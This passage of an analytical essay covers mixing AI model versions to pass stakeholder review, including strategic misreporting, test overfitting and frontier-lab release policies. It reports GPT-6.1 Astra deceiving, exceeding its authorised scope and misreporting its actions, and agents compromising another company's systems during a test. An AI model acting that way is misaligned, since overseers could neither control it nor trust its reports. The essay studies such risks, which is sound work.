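Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions and found rates of 6–20%. Consistency was lower on cases participants found difficult and among participants who weighed more of the patients' features. The researchers conclude that the changes are not just random noise. These results undermine the assumption that every question has the same error rate. A developer who estimated the rate from easy cases would repeat the hard questions far too few times.

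These participants chose between two patients, while a reviewer accepts or rejects a single proposal. The closest figure for a yes/no judgement comes from a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, summarised by Boerstler and colleagues, in which between 8% and 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice a few people to save others. None of these studies involved professional reviewers of AI systems, who may be more consistent because they have written standards and test results, or less consistent because their cases are more complicated. The 10% in the calculation above is therefore only a plausible rate for hard cases.

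### Bars that form during the review

Some reviewers don't have a settled bar when the questions begin. Shankar and colleagues found that grading outputs led people to change or refine their criteria, and named this *criteria drift*. Their participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they could say what their criteria were.

More recent studies of scoring tools describe similar behaviour. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), participants used a language model to score items and could edit its list of criteria. One participant scoring medical cases added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children than for adults. Another added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays in which these seemed to matter. In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own scoring guides to writing samples found logical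 flaws in the guides and corrected them as they went.

Such revisions may not be improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much they reflect a real change in standards and how much they are just reactions to the outputs people happen to be reviewing. In that study, some themes appeared less often in the criteria people wrote while reviewing outputs, perhaps because the concrete examples had narrowed their focus. Language models that wrote criteria showed the same tendency, so replacing human reviewers with models may not solve the problem.

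Criteria drift is a particular problem for bisection because the first answers remove the largest parts of the interval, and reviewers give them when they have the least experience of the versions. A developer could let reviewers study outputs from every version before the first question, and repeat the early questions at the end. Drift can also add a requirement as well as move the bar. If a customer starts with a limit on refusals and then adds one on harmful replies, each accept or reject answer depends on both limits.

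### What remains valid after a bar changes

If a stakeholder raises its bar and keeps the same scores, its acceptance region shrinks. If it lowers the bar, the region grows. Some of the earlier results therefore survive each change:

| Earlier result | If the bar rises | If the bar falls |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, or a cut learned from refusals | Still valid | May exclude mixtures that are now acceptable |
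| An acceptance | May no longer hold | Still valid |
| A mixture that everyone accepted | May fail | Still acceptable |
| A proof that no mixture exists | Still valid | May fail |

If the stakeholder's scores also change, nothing in the table is reliable, because the boundary can tilt to exclude some mixtures the stakeholder used to accept and include some they used to reject.

A proof that stakeholders' limits conflict may still hold after one of them relaxes a limit, if the gap it showed was large enough. In the weighted sum that proved the conflict between the regulator and the hospital, every mixture totals 14.5, but a mixture that met both limits would total at most 12.75. If the hospital relaxes its limit to 10%, that maximum rises to 13.75, so there is still no acceptable mixture. If the regulator then relaxes its limit to 0.36%, the maximum rises to exactly 14.5, and a mixture with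 80% strict traffic meets both limits. A developer who has kept the weights can check each announced change this way without asking the stakeholders anything.

If the limits are private, the developer can test the conflict with two questions, asking each party whether it accepts a mixture with 78.75% strict traffic, halfway between the two old boundaries. The regulator accepts the strict version alone, so if it refuses this mixture, it also refuses every mixture with less strict traffic. If the hospital accepts the lenient version alone and refuses this mixture, it also refuses every mixture with more strict traffic. Two refusals therefore prove that the conflict remains. Uncertainty near a bar is also least likely to distort the answers at this midpoint.

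### Dated answers and a final round

A later answer can overturn an earlier one, so the developer should record the date of each answer and the versions and test data it was based on. Suppose stakeholder 2 now refuses a mixture of 30% version 1 and 70% version 2, although its recorded turning point is 62.5%. Either the new answer is a slip or the bar has gone up. A second refusal on another day makes a slip less likely, but Keswani and colleagues found that one often cannot tell from choices alone why a person has changed their mind, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too. The developer can ask stakeholder 2 whether its standard has changed, which is outside the accept/reject model but takes only one question.

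If a stakeholder has changed only its bar, the developer doesn't need to relearn the whole boundary. All the coefficients in the learned condition share the denominator $\tau-u_r$, so a new bar $\tau$ multiplies them by the same factor. Suppose stakeholder 2 raises its bar from 0.7 to 0.8. Eight questions on the edge between versions 1 and 2 give a new turning point of 75%, so $c_2$ falls from 1.6 to 1.333. The factor is 5/6, so $c_3$ must fall from 0.6 to 0.5. This update takes eight questions instead of 19, and the developer can test the new condition with one or two more on the edge between versions 3 and 2.

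The most useful safeguard against wrong answers and revised bars is to ask every stakeholder about the final mixture, which also guards against curved boundaries. If the developer asks shortly before deployment, this catches both wrong boundaries and raised bars, and everyone judges the same proposal at the same time instead of in different weeks. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, one question per stakeholder is too few, because three stakeholders who all find the mixture acceptable would all say so only 73% of the time. If the developer asks each stakeholder five times and takes the majority answer, all three majorities are correct at least 97% of the time. These 15 questions make it unlikely that the developer deploys a mixture that somebody refuses, though they don't make the search itself reliable.

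### Choosing for slack

A mixture can pass the final round and still fail a week later if it is exactly at someone's bar, as the result of the 43-question run is for stakeholders 2 and 3. The developer could instead look for the mixture whose smallest slack is as large as possible. In the three-version example, all three stakeholders then have the same slack $s$. Stakeholder 3's condition gives the share of version 3, and stakeholder 1's condition then gives the share of version 1:

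$$x_3 = 0.125 + 1.25s, \qquad x_1 = 0.125 + 3.75s.$$

Version 2 gets the rest of the traffic, so stakeholder 2's score is $1 - 0.8x_1 - 0.5x_3$. Setting this equal to $0.7 + s$ gives $s = 0.1375/4.625 \approx 0.030$, and the mixture is (0.236, 0.601, 0.162). All three stakeholders could raise their bars by 0.029 at the same time and still accept this mixture.

Slack also protects against uncertainty near the bar. If each stakeholder perceives scores with a standard error of 0.01, stakeholders 2 and 3 each have a 50% chance of refusing the mixture from the 43-question run, so all three accept it only 25% of the time, but they all accept the mixture with equal slack more than 99% of the time.

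This calculation uses scores that the developer cannot see, and the result depends on their scales. If stakeholder 1 divided all its scores and its bar by ten, its answers would stay the same, but the mixture with the best equal slack would become (0.285, 0.583, 0.133). On the original scales, stakeholder 1 would then have a slack of 0.061, and the other two would have only 0.006 each.

The distance between mixtures, which Teh and Goldberg use to measure violations, avoids this problem. The developer can calculate it from the learned conditions and choose the mixture furthest from its nearest boundary. Here that mixture is (0.236, 0.598, 0.166), which is 0.050 from all three boundaries. It is nearly the same mixture as before, but the developer can now interpret the margin as a share of traffic. It could move up to 3.5% of all traffic from any version to any other without losing anyone's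 acceptance. The distance does not show how far a stakeholder could raise its bar on its own scale.

### When bars only tighten

Slack delays the next change of mixture but can't always prevent it. If stakeholders keep raising their bars, the developer has to keep shifting traffic, and each shift may mean new tests and different behaviour for users. Mathematicians study this as *convex body chasing*. A player sees convex sets one at a time and must move to a point inside each set before seeing the next. The aim is to keep the total distance moved small. *A Linear Lower Bound for Convex Body Chasing in Every Norm* (Christianson, 2026) traces the problem to a 1993 paper by Friedman and Linial.

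For the developer, each set contains the mixtures that everyone accepts at a given time. When bars only rise, each set lies inside the one before, and the sets are *nested*. Researchers compare the player's total movement with that of someone who knew all the sets in advance. The largest possible ratio of the first to the second is the *competitive ratio*. In the nested case, someone who knew the sets would move once, straight to the nearest point of the last set, because that point also lies in all the earlier ones.

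Suppose the developer starts with the mixture (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), and stakeholder 2 raises its bar to 0.8. The developer must move at least 12.5% of the traffic, and can shift it from version 1 to version 2. If stakeholder 3 then raises its bar from 0.3 to 0.32, version 3 needs a share of 15%, so the developer must move another 2.5%. Some of this must come from version 2, because stakeholder 1 would refuse if it all came from version 1. The total is 15%, while a developer who had foreseen both changes could have moved only 14.1%. The ratio in this small case is 1.07.

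With more versions, the ratio can be larger. The standard hard case starts at the centre of a cube in $d$ dimensions whose faces are at distance 1 from it. Each new set fixes one more coordinate at 1 or −1. The player cannot tell which it will be, and so may have to move at least 1 each time. After $d$ such steps the player has moved at least $d$, while the straight line from the centre to the final corner has length $\sqrt d$, so the ratio is at least $\sqrt d$.

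Upper limits on the ratio took longer to find. *Nested Convex Bodies are Chaseable* (2017) gave the first for nested sets that depends only on the dimension $d$, but it grows as $6^d(d!)^2$, which exceeds $10^{18}$ for ten versions. *A Nearly-Linear Bound for Chasing Nested Convex Bodies* (Argue, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) reduced it to the order of $d\log d$ for any way of measuring distance. For straight-line distance, *Chasing Nested Convex Bodies Nearly Optimally* (2018) lowered it to about $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the cube example. The same rate holds when distance is measured as the share of traffic that moves.

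If stakeholders can also lower their bars, the sets may move freely. Christianson proves that the ratio in this case grows at least in proportion to $d$, however one measures distance. An earlier method by Mark Sellke achieves that rate, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

As long as some mixture remains acceptable, the nested bounds limit the total amount of rerouting no matter how many times the bars rise. Any two mixtures are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so the total distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times the competitive ratio. The bounds cover only movement, though, and assume that the player sees each new set in full. A developer who receives only accept/reject answers also has to ask questions to find each new boundary.

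## Strategic answers and repeated attempts to pass review

Stakeholders can also give wrong answers on purpose. Choo and colleagues deliberately leave strategic answers out of their model, and Teh and Goldberg note that repeating questions, their remedy for random errors, does not correct strategic ones. A stakeholder who answers every question as if its standard were higher than it really is never contradicts itself, so the consistency checks that expose honest mistakes would miss it. The developer can also abuse the process by submitting proposals repeatedly until one passes.

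### What a stakeholder gains by overstating its bar

In the chatbot example, the safety team accepts a strict share of at least 62.5%, and the hospital accepts at most 70%. The table assumes the search picks the largest strict share that both accept, and shows what happens if the hospital claims a refusal limit below its true limit of 9%.

| Limit the hospital claims | Strict share chosen | Refusals | Harmful replies per 30,000 risky prompts |
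|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (true) | 70% | 9% | 132 |
| 8.5% | 65% | 8.5% | 144 |
| 8.25% | 62.5% | 8.25% | 150 |
| 8% | None | – | – |

The hospital gains most by claiming 8.25%, which uses up all the room the safety team leaves. If the hospital claims 8%, the search reports that no acceptable mixture exists, and the developer may start building a new version it doesn't need.

A hospital that doesn't know the safety team's limit risks losing an agreement if it claims a stricter limit than its real one. Choo and colleagues suggest that a stakeholder may judge a proposal against whatever would otherwise be deployed. By that standard, a chatbot exactly at the hospital's limit is no better for it than having no agreement, so an honest hospital gains nothing under this selection rule. Suppose the hospital thinks the safety team's minimum share is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Claiming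 a limit of 8% then gives it an even chance of an agreement with one percentage point fewer refusals, an average gain of half a point. No other claim has a higher average gain. The hospital's best strategy therefore prevents half of the possible agreements, including the one in the chatbot example.

A hospital that badly needs the chatbot would exaggerate less. In this calculation, it answers honestly if an agreement at its exact limit is worth at least as much to it as a two-point cut in refusals.

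Changing the selection rule only changes who has a reason to lie. If the developer picked the smallest strict share, the hospital would have no reason to lie, but the safety team could raise the share from 62.5% to 70% by claiming a limit of 0.44%. If the developer picked the midpoint, both would have a reason to lie, but each lie would move the result only half as far.

### Private limits and the right to refuse

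The same difficulty arises in trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a buyer and a seller of one object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. They prove that if both parties are free to stay out and no outsider adds money, no bargaining rules can produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They assume that the valuations are independent, that each can take any value in a continuous range, that these ranges overlap, and that both parties are risk neutral.

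The chatbot problem has the same structure, with the strict share in place of the price. The safety team, like a seller, wants a high share and has a minimum, while the hospital, like a buyer, wants a low share and has a maximum. The theorem applies, even though no money changes hands, if each party's gain from an agreement is proportional to the distance between the agreed share and its own limit, and neither gains anything without an agreement. In that case, if both parties answer in their own interest, no method of questioning can find an acceptable mixture every time one exists.

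In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the rules with the highest expected total gain produce a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For the chatbot, the parties would agree only if their two limits left at least 25 percentage points of room. An acceptable mixture would exist half of the time, but they would agree only 28% of the time.

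The parties can reach this maximum by each naming a share and splitting the difference if the two shares are compatible. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium for these rules, in which neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone. In that equilibrium, the safety team would claim to need at least 66.7% and the hospital would claim to accept at most 55%, so they would not agree.

The theorem has exceptions. Suppose everyone knows that the safety team's minimum is either 20% or 80% and that the hospital's maximum is either 0% or 60%. Both will then accept a proposal of 40% whenever agreement is possible. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the theorem applies again if there is even a small chance of values in between, so limiting the possible minimums and maximums to a fine grid is unlikely to help. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties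 can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough. This exception requires gains that are not proportional to the price, but under the average-score rule a party's score changes at a constant rate with the share.

### Unanimity in large groups

Large groups may fail to agree even when everyone is honest. If each of 500 customers independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a mixture, the chance that they all accept it is only 0.7%. The developer could compensate the few who would lose out, but then every customer would have a reason to claim a loss.

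In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study yes/no decisions that need everyone's consent. They prove that if people's gains and losses are private and independent, the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows "yes" is the efficient decision.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) reaches a similar result for people who know a lot about their neighbours but little about the group as a whole. Someone who exaggerates a loss risks blocking a deal that would benefit them. In a large group, one person's report hardly affects the decision, so this risk no longer deters anyone. The paper cites American oil fields, where owners broadly agreed that running each field as a single unit was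 efficient. In 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully run that way.

Both results concern efficient change in groups that need everyone's consent, and in Lehrer and Neeman's model the group pays the compensation itself. They are therefore most relevant to a developer who offers discounts to reluctant customers. Lehrer and Neeman also describe a case where agreement remains possible because everyone's interests move together and each report can be checked against the others. A developer with several similar hospitals as customers might compare their reports in this way.

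### Experiments with yes/no negotiation

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) simulated two software agents negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses. A mediator repeatedly changed one clause at random, and each agent accepted or rejected the result. A stubborn agent accepted a change only if it preferred the new contract to the last one both had accepted. A flexible agent also accepted some contracts it liked less, though fewer as time went on. The table shows the average payoffs, where 1 is the highest payoff an agent could get.

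| | Against a stubborn agent | Against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn agent's payoff | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Flexible agent's payoff | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Each agent does better by being stubborn, whatever the other does, but two stubborn agents do worse than two flexible ones, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Klein and colleagues also tried agents that started flexible and became stubborn if the other agent was. This reduced the flexible agent's loss but didn't eliminate it, because telling the two types apart took several hundred proposals, and the first 100 had already determined about half of the final joint payoff.

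Klein and colleagues then made the mediator flexible instead, and let the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. Honest agents reached 99% of the best joint payoff. But an agent that marked every vote as strong got 0.93 and left its honest partner with 0.66. To stop this, they limited how many more times one agent could win over the other's objection than the other had won over its own. With a maximum lead of three, the exaggerator got 0.78 and the honest agent 0.81.

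The remedy overrides objections, which a developer can't do to a stakeholder with a veto. But the dilemma may be milder for mixtures. In these contracts, the value of each clause depends on the others, so stubborn agents can get stuck at a contract that no single change would improve for both. Acceptable mixtures form one connected region, and a search that learns its boundaries doesn't get stuck this way. A stakeholder may still gain by refusing mixtures it could accept.

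### Making exaggeration less attractive

The developer can ask each stakeholder to commit to a bar before the search begins. The hospital then can't claim a limit of 8% and relax it to 8.25% when the search fails, so it risks losing the agreement if it exaggerates. That risk may not be enough to deter it, since the hospital in the earlier calculation had only one chance and still did best by claiming 8%. A published limit for all suppliers is a stronger deterrent, because a hospital that exaggerates it could lose other products too. Either commitment also makes it harder to revise a bar for honest reasons.

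Requiring stakeholders to give reasons when they reject a proposal makes some lies harder to sustain. If the hospital's current chatbot refuses 9% of harmless requests, the hospital would have to explain why a new one may refuse at most 8%. An auditor could check the explanation against the hospital's records without showing them to the developer. In the earlier calculation, the lie is worth half a percentage point of refusals on average. If audits catch one lie in ten, the penalty must be equivalent to at least five percentage points to deter it.

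Side payments can be expensive. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with valuations between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that makes every worthwhile sale happen is 1/6, as much as the buyer and seller together gain on average. A developer might still pay a customer this much if it values releasing the product far more. But paying a regulator or a safety team to relax its limit would defeat the purpose of the review.

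The developer can also fix one mixture in advance and ask each stakeholder about it only once. The answers then can't change the proposal, so nobody gains by refusing a mixture they would rather have than not. In the same example, a fixed price of 1/2 achieves 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% under the best bargaining rules. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

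The drawback is that the developer has to guess a good mixture without knowing the bars. Romer and Rosenthal's classic model of veto bargaining avoids this difficulty by assuming that the proposer knows the other side's preferences and makes a single offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) argue that many applications call for relaxing both assumptions. A developer who comes back with another mixture after each refusal gives stakeholders a reason to refuse the first one.

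### Passing a test without meeting the standard

Reviewers also have reason to be wary of the developer. Suppose the hospital judges mixtures on 1,000 hidden requests, sampled from everything its staff might ask. The strict version refuses 12% of harmless requests in general but happens to refuse only 11% of the sample, a difference of about one standard error. If the lenient version refuses 2% of both, a mixture with strict share $p$ has a measured refusal rate of $2 + 9p$ percent instead of $2 + 10p$. The search for the largest strict share the hospital accepts then ends at 77.8%. This mixture refuses exactly 9% of the sample, which is the hospital's limit, but would refuse 9.8% in use. Because the search ends exactly at the limit, any underestimate of the refusal rate puts the true rate above it.

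Further questions about the same versions don't make such errors larger. If the hospital scores every version on the same requests, a mixture's error is the weighted average of its versions' errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose the test has $n$ independently drawn requests, and the developer chose the $m$ versions before hearing any answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray by chance, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that no mixture's true refusal rate exceeds its measured rate by more than

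$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}},$$

however many questions the developer asks. With ten versions, 1,000 requests and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 5.1 percentage points, though typical errors are much smaller.

The danger grows when the developer responds to rejections by adding new versions. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a model and submits each variant to the hospital, but every variant's true refusal rate on harmless requests is still 10%. Each variant has a 16% chance of meeting the 9% limit by luck in a test of 1,000 requests. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 82%.

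The developer can also use earlier answers to decide what to build next. After $k$ yes/no answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, each leading to one final version. Putting $2^k$ in place of $m$ gives a limit of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 requests, 100 answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 6.0 percentage points. If the developer has to stop at the first acceptance, there are only $k$ ways to succeed, so $\ln k$ replaces $k\ln 2$ and the limit falls to 1.9 points.

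### Reusing a hidden test

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed a more general protection in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their method compares each result on the hidden data with the result on data the analyst already has. If the two are close, the analyst receives only the result on their own data. Otherwise, they receive the hidden result with random noise added. The hidden data can then be used for a very large number of questions, as long as the two results differ noticeably on few of them.

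Blum and Hardt studied competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). They describe an attack on a test with yes/no labels in which a competitor submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. After $k$ attempts on $n$ test items, the score can exceed the true accuracy by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, although the competitor has learned nothing about the task. Their alternative is a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. The error in the best score is then at most of order

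$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 10,000 test items, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the first quantity tenfold but the second by only about 10%.

An accept/reject review offers some of the same protection, because a fixed pass mark hides most changes in the score. Bisection weakens this protection by choosing proposals close to the pass mark, where a small change in the score changes the answer.

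Reusing a test does not always lead to serious overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting. But most competitors were trying to build good models, and a developer under pressure to pass a review may behave differently.

The evidence that companies select favourable results is clearer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They also found that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. A developer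 who privately tried many variants on a reviewer's test and reported only the one that passed would benefit in the same way.

### Fresh tests, limits on attempts, and slack

Asking every stakeholder about the final mixture doesn't protect against these errors if the reviewers reuse the same test data. The hospital should set aside some requests for a final test and use the rest during the search. The developer can then ask as many questions as it needs without learning anything about the final test. In the example with 77.8% strict traffic, the hospital would refuse the mixture 78% of the time if it used a fresh sample of 1,000 requests.

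A fresh test is much less useful if the developer can keep retrying. The model that actually refuses 10% of harmless requests has an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh 1,000-request tests. The hospital can use larger tests. With 10,000 requests per test, the model passes a single test less than 0.1% of the time, and at least one of ten less than 1% of the time. The hospital can also limit the number of final attempts, but this works only if it counts variants that the developer submits and then withdraws.

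A developer who expects a fresh final test has a reason to leave a margin. A mixture whose true refusal rate is 9%, exactly the hospital's limit, fails about half the time, however large the test is. With a strict share of 66.25%, halfway between the two parties' limits, the true refusal rate is 8.6%, and the mixture passes a test of 10,000 requests about 91% of the time.

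## How AI releases are approved, and whether the method fits

Choo and colleagues cite the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the EU AI Act, as examples of reviews in which one failed check can block a deployment. But only a handful of people in these reviews can veto a deployment. Most reviewers only advise, and few of the standards they apply are limits on an average rate.

### Who can block a release

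Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July 2026, company experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead.

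The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when the decision relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other developers already impose.

External reviewers have less power. They receive the report within a week of when the board does, after the two executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic requires an external review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

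At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), senior leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also left the decision to an internal body, which had to judge a model's safety case adequate before general release.

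Outside organisations have gained a larger role. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover publication and dispute resolution, but neither gives the evaluators the right to stop a release.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord of September 2026. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so each company will probably decide how much power its auditor has to block a release.

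The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer has to assess and reduce them, and the European Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release but cannot legally block their release.

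| Party | Can it block a release? | Standard | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Judgement of risks and benefits | Published, with redactions |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Only if the case relies on marginal risk | Judgement, partly a comparison with other developers | No set form |
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | Judgement of the evidence and reasoning | Published |
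| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Published in part |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | The same | Given to leadership |
| European Commission | After release | Legal duties | Required by law |

None of these parties sets its bar as a single number. Numbers appear in the definitions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for instance, would treat a model's ability to improve AI as critical if the model produced a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. But such numbers determine which safeguards a model needs, not how much of the traffic it may handle.

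Anthropic has moved away from fixed numbers. Its original policy required a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous capability levels. In 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from those levels, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An executive who judges such an argument can still answer "accept" or "reject", but there is little reason to expect the answer to follow a weighted average of the versions' scores.

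### Bars that move with the rules and with rivals

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Some revisions tightened the requirements, others relaxed them, and several redefined a term.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of three |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
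| February 2026 | 3.0 | The company no longer promises to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals do |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | New definition of the threshold for automated research; the company must disclose that it has made redactions |

The February 2026 revision was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original commitment was to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused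 while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day Anthropic rewrote the policy, points out that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy's requirements were therefore never as fixed as some readers believed.

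The current policy makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures at least match theirs. The first commitment can therefore become less strict as a rival catches up, and the second can become stricter as rivals improve their safeguards.

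*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a similar clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Such a clause makes the bar $\tau_i$ depend on what other developers do. In the chatbot example, suppose the safety team replaces its 0.5% limit with a rule that harmful replies must be no more common than in the best competing product. If that product has a rate of 0.6%, the strict version must handle at least 50% of conversations, and the hospital accepts anything up to 70%. If a competitor then releases a chatbot with a rate of 0.3%, the strict version must handle at least 87.5%, which is above the hospital's limit. No acceptable mixture remains, even though the developer's versions, the hospital's limit and the safety team's rule are unchanged.

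If two developers each promise only to match the other, their promises don't set a standard, because both can keep their word with a shared rate of 0.1% or of 1%. A search that treated each bar as a fixed number would find whichever level the two happened to be at.

A company can also change the standard it applies before it revises its written policy. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Its 2025 framework calls for halting further development when a capability is critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. By then OpenAI was already tightening its controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems. It paused some training for two weeks and kept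 its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, stated that the company now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and would revise the framework. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Anyone relying on the published framework alone would have missed the stricter alignment requirement, and earlier accept/reject answers would have been out of date within weeks.

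### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

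On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting the actions it had taken.

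GPT-6 Astra was the obvious model for OpenAI to mix with GPT-6.1, since it was already in use. If a new deployment had to score at least as high as GPT-6 Astra on both evaluations, no mixture that sent any traffic to GPT-6.1 could have passed. If the required scores were lower, a mixture with a small share of GPT-6.1 might have passed. For example, if GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope in 98% of tasks and GPT-6.1 in 94% (invented figures), a 97% requirement would allow GPT-6.1 up to 25% of the tasks, while a 98% requirement would allow it none.

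Jain also said that OpenAI wants model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. This suggests that OpenAI was judging the model itself, not the average over all its traffic. If so, even a 1% share would have been unacceptable. The failed test of honest reporting is another reason not to rely on the calculation, because a developer who depends partly on a model's own account of its actions may underestimate how often it exceeds its instructions and so give it too large a share.

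Requiring each model to match its predecessor also tends to raise the bar over time, because every improvement sets a higher standard for the next release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Refusing GPT-6.1 was also easier because users still had good alternatives. OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

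If OpenAI did judge the model itself, it could either retrain GPT-6.1 or restrict what the model could do, for example by requiring a person's approval for any step outside the original task. Either change would have added a new version to the options.

### How companies combine versions in practice

Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer fallback, and note that many deployments already include routing and fallback modes. But companies usually choose the route according to the user or the request, not at random. A/B tests are closer to the paper's random mixture, but they aren't designed to keep an average within a limit.

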